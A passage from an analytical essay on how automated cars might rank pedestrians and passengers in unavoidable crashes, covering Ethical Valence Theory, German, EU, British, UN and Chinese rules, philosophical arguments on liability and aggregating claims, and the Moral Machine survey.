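Evans and colleagues write that a car's object classification software can detect age. It may well distinguish a small child from an adult, but it is unlikely to distinguish a 17-year-old pedestrian from a 19-year-old one, and the table puts those two four classes apart. Judging the ages of people inside another vehicle is even harder. In the street example, the order of the two cars depends entirely on their passengers' ages, which the automated car would have to estimate through an oncoming car's windscreen.

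Evans and colleagues mention that passengers could enter their ages, or that vehicles could exchange them by radio. But some passengers would falsely claim to have a child on board to raise their car's rank. Cars would also share their passengers' personal details with every vehicle nearby, for use in a situation that would almost never arise.

If older people were given a higher valence because they are frail, harm would be counted twice. A higher valence for children could rest on something else, such as how much of their lives they have left. Evans and colleagues point out that some cultures value the old more, while others value the young more. If each country set its own valences, a car might reverse its ranking of a child and a pensioner when it crossed a border.

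Ranking road users by age doesn't reward any behaviour, because nobody can choose how old they are. The objection to it is therefore about equality rather than incentives. The ranking gives some people a lower place because of something they can't control.

### Fault and being the passenger

Ranking road users by fault would not count harm twice, because breaking a traffic rule does not make a person physically more fragile. It would also reward people for following the rules. A car can sense some of the facts it would need to judge fault, such as whether a light was red or another vehicle had crossed the centre line.

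But fault is a legal judgement that people normally reach after an investigation. A pedestrian who steps into the road may have misread a signal or may be avoiding an obstacle on the pavement. Even when the fault is clear, moving someone down the ranking could lead to their death for an offence usually punished with a small fine. Counting fault could also weaken a ranking's protection of children, because young children are among the people least able to follow traffic rules.

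A rule based on involvement avoids some of these problems. Under the Rawlsian rule in Evans and colleagues' 2023 chapter, the car must not endanger people who had no part in the situation. The rule would protect someone standing on the pavement without anyone having to decide who in the road was to blame.

A car can easily identify its own passengers. Being a passenger is not a measure of injury, so a valence based on it would not count harm twice. Evans and colleagues suggest that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf and expect it to favour them and their families. The researchers think some partiality of this kind may be morally admirable, provided the passengers' interests are not the only thing that counts.

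Partiality towards passengers can enter the theory through either the valence or the moral profile. A designer who gave passengers a high valence and then chose a profile that protected them first would count the same relationship twice. Favouring passengers would encourage people to travel in automated cars, which could save lives if those cars are safer than human drivers. But if every manufacturer favoured its own passengers, pedestrians would bear more of the risk and get nothing in return.

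### What German law allows

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving one person, it should "save the one in the car". After an outcry, the company stated that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives.

The German transport ministry had just set up an ethics commission on automated driving, which published twenty rules in June 2017. Three of them deal with unavoidable harm:

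- **Rule 7** puts human life above animals and property. The software must accept damage to them if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8** concerns "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a choice between one life and another. It holds that these depend on the specific situation and that nobody can program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
- **Rule 9** prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

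The 2020 model complies with rule 7 because it counts damage to a wall as no harm, whatever the wall's historical or sentimental value. The six-class ranking breaks rule 9.

Rule 8 supports the view that nobody should program a ranking. The commission compares software with a human driver who kills one person to save several others. In German law that driver acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that they were not culpable. The court judges the circumstances after the event, and the commission doubts that anyone can turn such a judgement into a general rule in advance. This is a good reason not to claim that a ranking is beyond dispute, but a weaker reason to have no ranking at all. The car will still hit someone, and without a ranking, factors that nobody has examined may determine whom it hits.

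The last part of rule 9 gives some people outside the car priority over its occupants. A person on the pavement has not helped to create the danger, so the car may not hit that person to save its occupants. A pedestrian crossing the road is harder to classify, because they take part in traffic but add very little danger to it.

The commission's rules were only advice, but in July 2021 Germany made part of them law in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every available action would damage some legally protected interest, the system must consider how important each interest is, giving human life the highest priority. If every available action would endanger someone's life, the system may make "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

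Section 1e does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims or mention passengers. Being a passenger is not obviously a personal characteristic like age or gender, so a manufacturer could have argued that the law allowed it to favour passengers. A 2022 German decree on the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles dealt with this by forbidding manufacturers to treat the protection of people outside the vehicle as less important than the protection of people inside it. The provision is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark.

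### What European law allows

The European Commission adopted similar rules for the whole European Union on 5 August 2022. They are in Annex II of the regulation, among the requirements for emergencies:

- **Point 2.1.1.1** applies "in the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life". The driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
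- **Point 2.1.1.2** concerns human life outside the vehicle, whose protection "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it.
- **Point 2.1.2** states that the vulnerability of the road users involved "should be taken into account" when the system tries to avoid a collision or reduce its effects.

A ban on "weighting" may be narrower than the German commission's ban on "any distinction". Suppose a car protects an old pedestrian over a younger one because it predicts that the old pedestrian would suffer worse injuries. The car has distinguished between them by age, which the commission's rule 9 prohibits. The manufacturer could argue that the car has not weighted them by age under the EU rule, because it gave equal importance to equal injuries. The manufacturer could also cite point 2.1.2, since frailty is a form of vulnerability. But age would still have determined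 which pedestrian the car hit.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "personal characteristics". Age and gender clearly qualify, but a manufacturer could argue that the ban covers neither helmets, which people wear, nor fault, which depends on what they do. That argument might succeed in court, but it would not resolve Goodall's objection.

Point 2.1.1.1 also applies only when lives are at risk and the danger is unavoidable, but the 2023 version of the theory uses valence weights in ordinary driving too. Read literally, the point would not stop a car from routinely leaving more room for children than for adults. Few people would object to that, but the same gap would allow a car to leave less room for a group with a low valence.

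*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules on 3 March 2026 but left Annex II unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. These cars may travel at up to 30 km/h, which is above the 25 km/h danger threshold for pedestrians in Evans and colleagues' table. The amendment requires the parking system to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are already in its path, and it does not cover choices between victims in car parks. Regulators can demand complete collision avoidance more easily in a car park, where they control the speed, than on an ordinary street.

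### The ranking without age

Removing age from the 2020 table merges classes A, B and E into pedestrians, and classes C, D and F into passengers. Two classes remain:

| Class | Road user |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Vehicle passenger |

This ranking does put pedestrians first, moving an adult on foot from the fifth of six classes to the first of two. Evans and colleagues expect that classifying people by type of road user could satisfy the German restrictions. Being a pedestrian is a circumstance rather than a personal feature, because a person becomes one by getting out of a car. They concede that some critics would still object because the vehicle would be discriminating between its potential victims.

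In the street example, the pedestrian still comes first, but the order of the two cars may change. The oncoming car previously ranked above the automated car because it carried a child and a pensioner. When age is ignored, the oncoming car has two passengers and the automated car has three. If the software ranks groups by size, this change, meant to prevent age discrimination, would move the automated car's own occupants up to second place and the oncoming car's down to last.

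A designer could instead treat the two cars as tied and compare the claims of the people in them. Evans and colleagues expect more such ties when a ranking uses few features. In a tie, the car protects the person facing the worst harm, subject to its moral profile. This approach also avoids offsetting victims against one another. It is unclear whether the German commission would allow the headcount, because it prohibited offsetting but accepted general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

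Two classes are too few for a real street, which also has cyclists and motorcyclists. Putting them with pedestrians in a single class of vulnerable road users would keep the ranking simple, but it would rank a pedestrian and a fast motorcyclist equally. If they had their own classes instead, the designer would need a reason other than greater exposure to injury for ranking each class above the next.

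### Whether people outside must come first

The EU rule that people outside the car must not be subordinated clearly bars manufacturers from programming a car to protect its occupants' lives at the expense of anyone outside. The rule is ambiguous about what manufacturers should do instead.

On the plainest reading, treating both people equally is enough, because subordinating one person's protection to another's means ranking it lower. The commission did not write that people outside the car take priority, though it easily could have.

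However, the rule does not prevent a manufacturer from ranking occupants below people outside the car, so both an equal ranking and a "pedestrians first" ranking would satisfy it. The car can follow the instruction to take vulnerability into account by estimating each person's injuries accurately, so that instruction need not mean that the law requires priority for pedestrians. A pedestrian would then often receive more protection because of a stronger claim, without having a higher valence.

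Equality has to apply to the moral profile as well as the ranking. Evans and colleagues describe a profile called "risk-averse altruism", which protects the highest-ranked road user unless the car's passengers face severe harm. If the passengers and a pedestrian both face severe harm, the car protects its passengers. In the cases where lives are most likely to be at stake, this profile would therefore produce the result that the EU rule forbids, even if pedestrians ranked highest.

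Despite its name, the "threshold egoism" profile may fit the rule better. It protects the passengers until someone ranked above them faces severe harm, and then protects that person. The remaining difficulty is that the car favours its passengers in less severe collisions. The threshold allows up to a 10% chance of serious injury, and some of those injuries could be fatal. This weakens a manufacturer's possible reply that the rule concerns human life and that nobody's life is at risk below the threshold.

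The ban on subordination also fills a gap in the rest of the regulation, which defines a risk as "unreasonable" if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle. A car could pass this test by making its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe. The ban gives pedestrians some protection against this in emergencies, but to enforce it, an inspector would have to examine the car's decisions as well as its total number of injuries.

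### The British hierarchy of road users

In January 2022, the British government added a hierarchy of road users to the Highway Code, with those most at risk in a collision at the top. Rule H1 lists pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists as the people most likely to be injured, with children, older adults and disabled people more at risk. Under the rule, people in charge of the vehicles that can do the greatest harm have the greatest responsibility for reducing danger.

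One argument for using this hierarchy in an automated car is that the public already knows the code and the government has approved it, so a manufacturer would not have to invent its own. An automated car can also do far more harm than a cyclist, so its designers would seem to have the greater responsibility under rule H1.

But the hierarchy deals with how carefully people should behave towards one another before a crash. It does not follow that a driver who must take more care must also accept death to save someone higher in the order. The inference is even weaker when the car has to choose between two people outside it. A cyclist must not endanger pedestrians, but that is no reason for a car to hit the cyclist instead of a pedestrian when the cyclist has done nothing wrong. Under the code, everyone must still behave responsibly, whatever their place in the hierarchy.

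The hierarchy fits the use of valences in ordinary driving much better. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Engineers could set a minimum distance from this advice instead of deriving it from people's opinions about imaginary crashes, as Evans and colleagues' method for fitting the weights would require.

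Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer. These aims do not rank road users, and the Act does not turn the hierarchy into a rule for crashes.

### The United Nations and China

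A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the regulation's main requirements. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must manage its safety throughout its life, test it, record data and monitor it on the road. None of these requirements ranks road users or specifies how a manufacturer should choose between them.

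In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the regulation. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them object, so the outcome remains open until the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect sooner, within about a month.

The drafters did discuss who counts as a road user. At a meeting in May 2026, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to consider the proposal further. The draft already lists animal behaviour as something a car may have to deal with, but this leaves open whether an animal has a claim of its own. Even if it does,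 Germany's rule 7 would put protecting people first.

The same reports describe a regulation that relies more on a "safety case", a manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, than on tests with fixed pass marks. A manufacturer could use the safety case to explain and defend a priority ranking, but an assessor would have no official ranking to compare it with.

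China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025. They put human life and safety first, which favors a person over a parked car but doesn't help in choosing between a pedestrian and a passenger. China is also preparing a national technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the UN's parallel draft for a global technical regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

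## Reasons for and against putting people outside the vehicle first

European law lets a manufacturer rank its car's occupants equal to or below people outside the car, so choosing between the two needs a moral argument. Some arguments support giving priority only to people on the pavement, some support giving it to pedestrians in the road as well, and others support giving the occupants a little extra weight.

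### Vulnerability

The most familiar argument for putting people outside first starts from their injuries:

1. In most collisions, people outside the car suffer worse injuries than its occupants.
2. When a car must harm someone, it should protect whoever stands to suffer the worst injury.
3. Therefore, the car should protect people outside before its occupants.

The premises are plausible, but they only support protecting whoever faces the worst injury. That is usually, but not always, the person outside the vehicle. If a car must either knock over a cyclist at walking pace or drive off a bridge, its occupants face the worse injury, so the same premises support protecting them.

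Software that estimates injuries already gives vulnerability the weight the premises require, so adding a high valence for vulnerability counts it twice. Suppose a pedestrian has a 20% chance of dying if the car goes straight on, and a lone passenger has a 30% chance of dying if it hits a wall. The 20% already includes the pedestrian's vulnerability. If the designer also doubles the pedestrian's weight for being vulnerable, the comparison becomes 40 against 30, and the car hits the wall even though that carries the higher risk of death.

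The 2020 model can count pedestrians' vulnerability three times: in the harm score, in a danger threshold that is lower for them than for people in a frontal crash, and in a ranking that puts them above passengers of the same age. Evans and colleagues could reply that a valence records what the public accepts and does not measure harm. The model would then contain no arithmetical mistake, but the public may favour pedestrians only because cars injure them more badly. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people about cases in which pedestrians and passengers face the same injury.

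A designer might defend the extra weight as a safety margin, in case the car underestimates injuries to pedestrians. But the margin should then shrink as the data improve, and should not apply where the estimates are already good.

A better defence is that vulnerability is partly a product of policy, which doesn't depend on the injury in the collision at hand. Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2022) take this view of vulnerability in *A transport justice approach to integrating vulnerable road users with automated vehicles*, because motorists dominate the road space in many places and few policies put pedestrians' safety first. Pedestrians and cyclists make up 26% of road deaths worldwide, and motorcycle riders and their passengers another 28%. A European Commission expert group has called for action to reduce this inequality, which may mean that cars have to adapt to vulnerable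 road users. As an example of the opposite approach, Martínez-Buelvas and colleagues cite American government funding for beacons that pedestrians would wear so that automated cars could detect them.

This gives a reason for priority that doesn't count the same injury twice, but the reason applies to groups and may not fit the people in a particular collision. The pedestrian may have just parked an SUV, and the passenger may be a blind person who has spent years walking on bad pavements. Giving priority to people outside the vehicle in a few unavoidable collisions would also do little to correct the imbalance. The argument supports lower speeds and wider passing distances much more strongly, because they affect everyone who walks or cycles.

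Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles submission* suggests that favouring more vulnerable road users may "deliver the greatest benefit", even though it may put passengers at more risk. If the aim is the greatest benefit, a car with accurate injury estimates would achieve it without ranking road users.

### Who brings the danger

Another argument for putting people outside first is that the occupants brought the danger with them. The philosopher Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines that Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or take Jerry into a ravine, and either choice carries a high risk of death. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

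1. Jerry chose to use the car. He knew or should have known that this might put someone in serious danger, and he had a reasonable alternative.
2. Anyone who makes such a choice is liable, to some degree, to bear the harm that results.
3. Janey is not liable.
4. A third party who can direct the harm towards either of them should normally direct it towards the person who is liable.
5. The programmer is a third party.
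6. Therefore, the programmer should make the car direct more of the risk towards Jerry.

Here, a person is "liable" to a particular harm if they have lost the right not to suffer it. They need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything.

Kauppinen considers the objection that Jerry did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck clears Jerry of blame, but someone must still bear the harm from his choice, and it is fairer that he should bear it than Janey. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk if it implied that driving was wrong. Kauppinen's argument avoids this problem because it allows Jerry to make the trip while still holding that he, rather than Janey, should bear any resulting harm.

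The claim that Jerry had a reasonable alternative is easier to challenge. If the automated car is safer than his own driving, he reduced the risk to people like Janey if he would otherwise have driven himself, but he increased it if he would otherwise have walked. A blind person who lives miles from a bus stop may have no reasonable alternative, and Kauppinen's own condition would excuse them. The argument therefore applies best to people who could easily have travelled another way, and the car cannot identify them.

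People sometimes also argue that passengers should take the risk because they benefit from the trip. This argument is fairly weak by itself, since pedestrians also benefit from vehicles that deliver their shopping or take them to hospital. It is more persuasive when the person outside gets nothing from automated cars and never agreed to have them nearby.

Janey is also an unusually favourable example because she is nowhere near the road. A pedestrian who crosses a street has made a choice that could foreseeably lead to a collision. Kauppinen regards the risk a sunbather creates as negligible compared with that of moving a large machine at speed near unprotected people. A pedestrian crossing on a green signal seems close to Janey's position, but one who walks between moving cars does not.

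Even in Janey's case, Kauppinen's argument does not support giving her absolute priority, which would mean protecting her every time. A careful user like Jerry has only a low degree of liability, so fairness would have him and Janey share the burden. Since they can't each take part of a crash, the software could choose at random whose life to risk, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of choosing Jerry's and a one-in-five chance of choosing Janey's.

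### People with no part in the situation

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) defend special protection for people "uninvolved" in a crash, such as someone on the pavement or in a roadside café. German law gives such people similar protection. Hübner and White leave open how to define the uninvolved, but suggest one definition based on rights and another based on claims.

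The definition based on rights comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In her example, a doctor with a small supply of a drug may use it to save five patients rather than one who needs all of it, but may not kill a patient and use their organs to save five others. Foot argues that people have a negative right not to be harmed, which normally outweighs other people's positive right to help. On this definition, someone is uninvolved if they would be unharmed if the car took no action.

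Under the definition based on claims, which comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone is uninvolved if they can legitimately expect to be safe where they are, did not choose to enter traffic and perhaps gain nothing from self-driving cars. A driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition, because only a swerve would put them in danger, but involved under Thomson's, because they chose to join the traffic.

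In the street example, the pedestrian is in the car's path and has entered the road, so they are involved on either definition. Taken literally, the definition based on rights may also protect the car's own occupants. They would be unharmed if the car went straight on and hit the pedestrian, so swerving into the wall would harm people who were otherwise safe. Hübner and White derive only a ban on swerving into occupied places.

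One way to avoid this result is to deny that going straight on counts as taking no action. It would be odd to say that a car that runs into a pedestrian and kills them has failed to help them. The distinction between doing harm and failing to help makes more sense when the danger comes from something other than the car. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the motorcycle hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing them but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, even though more people will die. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* concludes that self-driving cars need some constraint against doing harm, but that nobody has settled what form it should take.

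Hübner and White accept that the car should minimise harm among the people who are involved. They therefore put people on the pavement first, but do not rank a pedestrian in the road above the occupants.

### Acting for the passengers

The case for favouring occupants begins with the car's relationship to them:

1. An automated car acts on its passengers' behalf and replaces the driving that they would otherwise do.
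2. People may give some extra weight to their own safety and their family's.
3. Whatever acts on their behalf may give their safety the same extra weight.
4. Therefore, the car may favour its passengers to some extent.

Keeling mentions the related possibility that manufacturers have a special obligation to protect their cars' passengers. Neither idea specifies how much extra weight passengers' safety may be given.

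Kauppinen tests this with a human driver. Sherry's car goes out of control and heads for Peter, a sunbather. She can save him only by steering into a ravine. Many philosophers think morality does not require people to give up their lives for strangers, so Sherry may be allowed to let the car continue. But if the car were already heading for the ravine, she would not be allowed to steer it into Peter.

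Kauppinen does not think Jerry can have even this limited permission built into his car. Sherry would almost certainly be giving up her life, whereas someone who accepts a rule in advance takes on only a tiny risk. At Schwartz's assumed rate of one forced choice in every 12 billion miles, a person who travels 500,000 miles in a lifetime has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of ever facing one. Asking people to accept that risk rather than have their cars kill someone else to save them is not very demanding.

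This allows some modest partiality, such as refusing to risk a passenger's life to spare a pedestrian a broken leg, though comparing the two claims would give the same answer without favouring passengers.

The argument from adoption does not depend on any special relationship:

1. Automated cars could save many lives, but only if people use them.
2. Many people will refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them.
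3. Therefore, protecting occupants first would save more lives overall.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned in 2016 that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise harm could increase the total number of deaths by delaying the cars' adoption. Hübner and White quote this warning.

This argument is serious because even a small drop in adoption could mean many more deaths. About 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, and in the most optimistic forecasts that Evans and colleagues cite, automated cars prevent 90% of accidents. If deaths fell in proportion, that would save about 1.2 million lives a year. A rule that put off one traveller in a thousand could then lead to about 1,200 more deaths a year. Schwartz's assumed rate gives only about 1,000 forced choices a year, so even if one life depended on each, the rule would affect fewer lives in those choices than through adoption.

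Whether people would stay away from these cars is an empirical question. The reasoning also has a moral problem, because a manufacturer could use it to defend almost any privilege its customers demanded at other people's expense. Hübner and White add that society has to accept the cars too, and it may not if the cars fail to protect people who have nothing to do with them.

### Why owners should not choose

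Hübner and White describe an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that everyone would be worse off if each owner could decide whether their car minimises total harm or protects its own occupants. Giving owners this choice might seem to respect both partiality and altruism. But suppose two owners each face a yearly risk of death of 2 in a million if both cars minimise total harm, and 3 in a million if both protect their occupants. If only one car protects its occupants, its owner's risk falls to 1 in a million and the other owner's rises to 4. Each owner is safer with a car that protects its occupants, whatever the other does, so both choose one and face a risk of 3 in a million instead of 2.

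This is a prisoner's dilemma. A common rule would solve it, but manufacturers are unlikely to adopt one by themselves. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms would accept ethical limits that reduced their profits, because they are set up to satisfy their customers. A pedestrian is in an even weaker position than the two owners, with no car to program and nothing to bargain with.

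Gogoll and Müller think the common rule should be to minimise harm. Nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so they should assume every position is equally likely. If one pedestrian and five passengers are in danger, a rule that saves the pedestrian gives each person a 5 in 6 chance of dying, while a rule that saves the passengers reduces it to 1 in 6. A self-interested person would therefore choose the rule that saves the passengers.

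Hübner and White compare this with John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill them to provide organs for several patients. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, but almost everyone thinks it is wrong. The comparison is a good objection to running over someone on the pavement to save five passengers. It is a weaker objection when the pedestrian is already in the car's path, because that person is already involved.

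The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful. Someone who walks everywhere is much more likely to be the pedestrian and would have good reason to reject the rule.

### Comparing claims one person at a time

Ethical Valence Theory rests partly on contractualism. T. M. Scanlon developed its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He tests a principle by considering what objection each individual could make on their own behalf. Someone may reasonably reject a principle if it burdens them badly and an alternative would not burden anyone else as much.

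Contractualism can support putting people outside the vehicle first without measuring injuries. Kauppinen draws on Scanlon's idea that a person's objection to a risk is weaker if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Jerry could have avoided the risk, so his objection to bearing it is weaker than Janey's.

The competing-claims model, which the theory also draws on, compares people's interests in outcomes directly. In Thomas Nagel's and Alex Voorhoeve's versions, someone has a stronger claim the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Nagel compares claims in pairs and favors the outcome where the strongest complaint from any one person is weakest. This method gives a sensible answer when a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or cause a rockslide that destroys a thousand parked cars. No car owner has as strong a complaint as the cyclist, so Kauppinen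 thinks the driver should cause the rockslide.

The same method gives much less comfortable answers when all the claims are serious. Suppose a car must either go straight and endanger one pedestrian or hit a wall and endanger its five adult passengers. The percentages below are chances of death, and the last four columns show whom each method protects. The method in the last column adds up only claims that are at least half as strong as the strongest one.

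| Pedestrian's risk | Each passenger's risk | Person by person, no ranking | Pedestrian has strict priority | Fewest expected deaths | Similar claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Tie | Pedestrian | Passengers | Passengers |
| 50% | 12% | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Passengers | Pedestrian |
| 20% | 50% | Passengers | Pedestrian | Passengers | Passengers |

In the first row, strict priority leads to 2.5 expected deaths instead of 0.5. In the third, it leads to 2.5 instead of 0.2, and it overrides five people whose claims are each stronger than the pedestrian's. Adding another 50 passengers would not change the choice. The threshold egoism profile leads to the same choices as strict priority here because the pedestrian faces severe harm in every row.

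The third row is a particular problem for Ethical Valence Theory. Comparing claims person by person favours the passengers, so the extra deaths result from the theory's ranking, not from contractualism.

### Letting similar claims add up

Scanlon's own treatment of equal claims would save the five passengers in the first row. The pedestrian's claim balances one passenger's, and the other four passengers' claims break the tie, because otherwise they could object that their lives made no difference to the decision. A strict ranking rules out this tie-break because it never treats the pedestrian's claim and a passenger's as equal.

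Voorhoeve also lets claims add up if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Kauppinen adapts this into a rule that cars should minimise "the sum of morally relevant expected harms". Five deaths are added up and weighed against one death, but damage to cars is not weighed against an injured arm, even if a thousand cars are damaged. This seems to match most people's reactions better than only counting people or only comparing claims in pairs.

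It needs a cut-off, though, and any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary. In the second row of the table, a passenger's claim is only 24% as strong as the pedestrian's. That claim doesn't count if the cut-off is a half, but it does if the cut-off is a fifth, and the car would then protect the passengers. Kauppinen leaves the exact comparison of harms to judgement, which a programmer can't do.

Once claims add up, a designer who favours pedestrians also has to state how much more a pedestrian's claim counts. In the first row, the pedestrian's claim needs a weight of more than 5 to outweigh the passengers' claims. With a weight of 2, the pedestrian would outweigh one equally endangered passenger but not three. Strict priority gives the pedestrian's claim unlimited weight without stating so.

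### Equal chances

Some philosophers reject both ranking people's claims and counting how many people would be harmed. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that each person loses only their own life and that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths. Taurek would toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving five, to give each person an equal chance.

John Broome gave a different argument for lotteries in a 1990 essay on fairness. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery at least gives them equal chances of getting it. But Broome regards fairness as one consideration among several, so saving enough additional lives can outweigh it.

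If one pedestrian or five passengers must die, tossing a coin leads to three expected deaths, compared with one if the car always saves the five. A weighted lottery that gave the five passengers a 5 in 6 chance of being saved would lead to about 1.7. Two extra expected deaths are a large loss to accept for the sake of fairness, and most people would find the coin toss hard to justify. When one pedestrian and one passenger face equal harm, however, tossing a coin adds no expected deaths, and neither can complain that the car treated them as less important.

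Randomising is one of the options that the French ethics committee listed, and software can do it more easily than a human driver can. Someone still has to make a moral judgement about when two claims are equal, and whether an 18% risk and a 20% risk are close enough for a lottery.

### Braking without choosing

The simplest way to avoid trading lives is to have the car brake and stay in its lane. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so would put others at risk. Hölzer (2025) also argues in *Enter Technico* that braking should be the default, because a swerve adds dangers that the car cannot reliably predict. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity. According to Hölzer, the UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems already allow an evasive manoeuvre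 only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause another collision and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Braking by default protects people on the pavement and in other lanes without anyone having to rank them. But it is not neutral between occupants and pedestrians, because in the street example the car always hits the pedestrian and spares the occupants. Lawlor's rule might allow the car to swerve into the wall, depending on whether its own passengers count as "others". Hölzer recognises that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of risk from occupants to vulnerable road users. A regulator that chose braking as the default would therefore still have to check who was getting hurt.

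In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue that it is a mistake to look for a morally correct answer. They treat how to program every car on the road as a political question, about what a community should do given its aims and the means available, rather than a moral question, about what an individual should do about other people's interests. This is a good reason to leave the choice to a public body instead of a manufacturer. But the members of that body would still need reasons for their votes, and a majority that rarely walks could easily vote to put pedestrians last.

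### A pedestrian who ran out against the lights

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road against a red signal, and the car can save them only by hitting a wall. The argument from vulnerability still favours the pedestrian if they would suffer the worse injury, but the argument from risk creation may now favour the passengers.

Kauppinen compares two cases. In one, three friends race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck, whose driver can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer at him, even though three people may die instead of one. In the other, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road that they reasonably believe is closed. Kauppinen thinks it would be right to avoid them by steering at a lone bystander, because nobody is liable and fewer people would die. Hübner and White would presumably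 disagree, since the bystander is still uninvolved.

Kauppinen argues that a person is liable only if they could have known about the risk, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. An adult who runs across on red to catch a bus meets all three conditions. A six-year-old chasing a ball does not understand the risk, and someone running from an attacker has no reasonable alternative. The car may be unable to distinguish between these cases.

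Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future cars can tell such cases apart, and sees this as a reason to restrict automated driving where there are many pedestrians or human drivers. Hölzer expects that most forced choices would result from unlawful behaviour, and thinks it questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. If Hölzer is right, a strict "pedestrians first" rule would often make passengers suffer for someone else's recklessness.

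Software that assumes anyone crossing on red is reckless will sometimes wrongly sacrifice a child, while software that ignores the signal will sometimes harm passengers to save a reckless adult. Harming the passengers is acceptable when they would only be bruised, because even a reckless adult does not deserve to die for crossing on red, but it is much harder to accept when they would probably die. This counts against giving pedestrians strict priority, though it still allows the car to impose minor injuries on its passengers to save a pedestrian's life.

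### A child passenger

A child passenger did not choose the trip and could not have refused it. Kauppinen's argument, which he sets out for a car with a single user, bases liability on voluntary action, so it cannot make the child liable. The child is in the same moral position as Janey in the park. The parent who ordered the car may be liable, but that liability cannot pass to the child.

A ranking that puts all occupants last places a child who had little or no choice about the trip below an adult who stepped into the road without looking. The 2020 ranking avoids this by putting children in cars above adults on foot, but only by using age, which European law excludes from the weighting of lives. Hospital patients and people with severe learning disabilities may have had just as little choice about the trip.

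Kauppinen's lottery cannot solve the problem either. A parent travelling alone might have a four-in-five chance of bearing the harm, while a child travelling alone should have the same chance as Janey. When the two travel together, one manoeuvre determines what happens to both, so the car cannot put more risk on the parent without also putting it on the child.

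## What surveys and experiments say about priority

Moral arguments do not settle how much extra protection, if any, people outside the car should get. Evans and colleagues want designers to use surveys to learn what the public will accept. Researchers have been running such surveys for about a decade. Respondents generally care much more about how many people would die than about whether those people are on foot or in the car.

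### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online game that opened in June 2016. In each scenario, an automated car's brakes have failed, and players choose whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The scenarios vary in nine ways, including the groups' age and size, whether they are pedestrians or the car's passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

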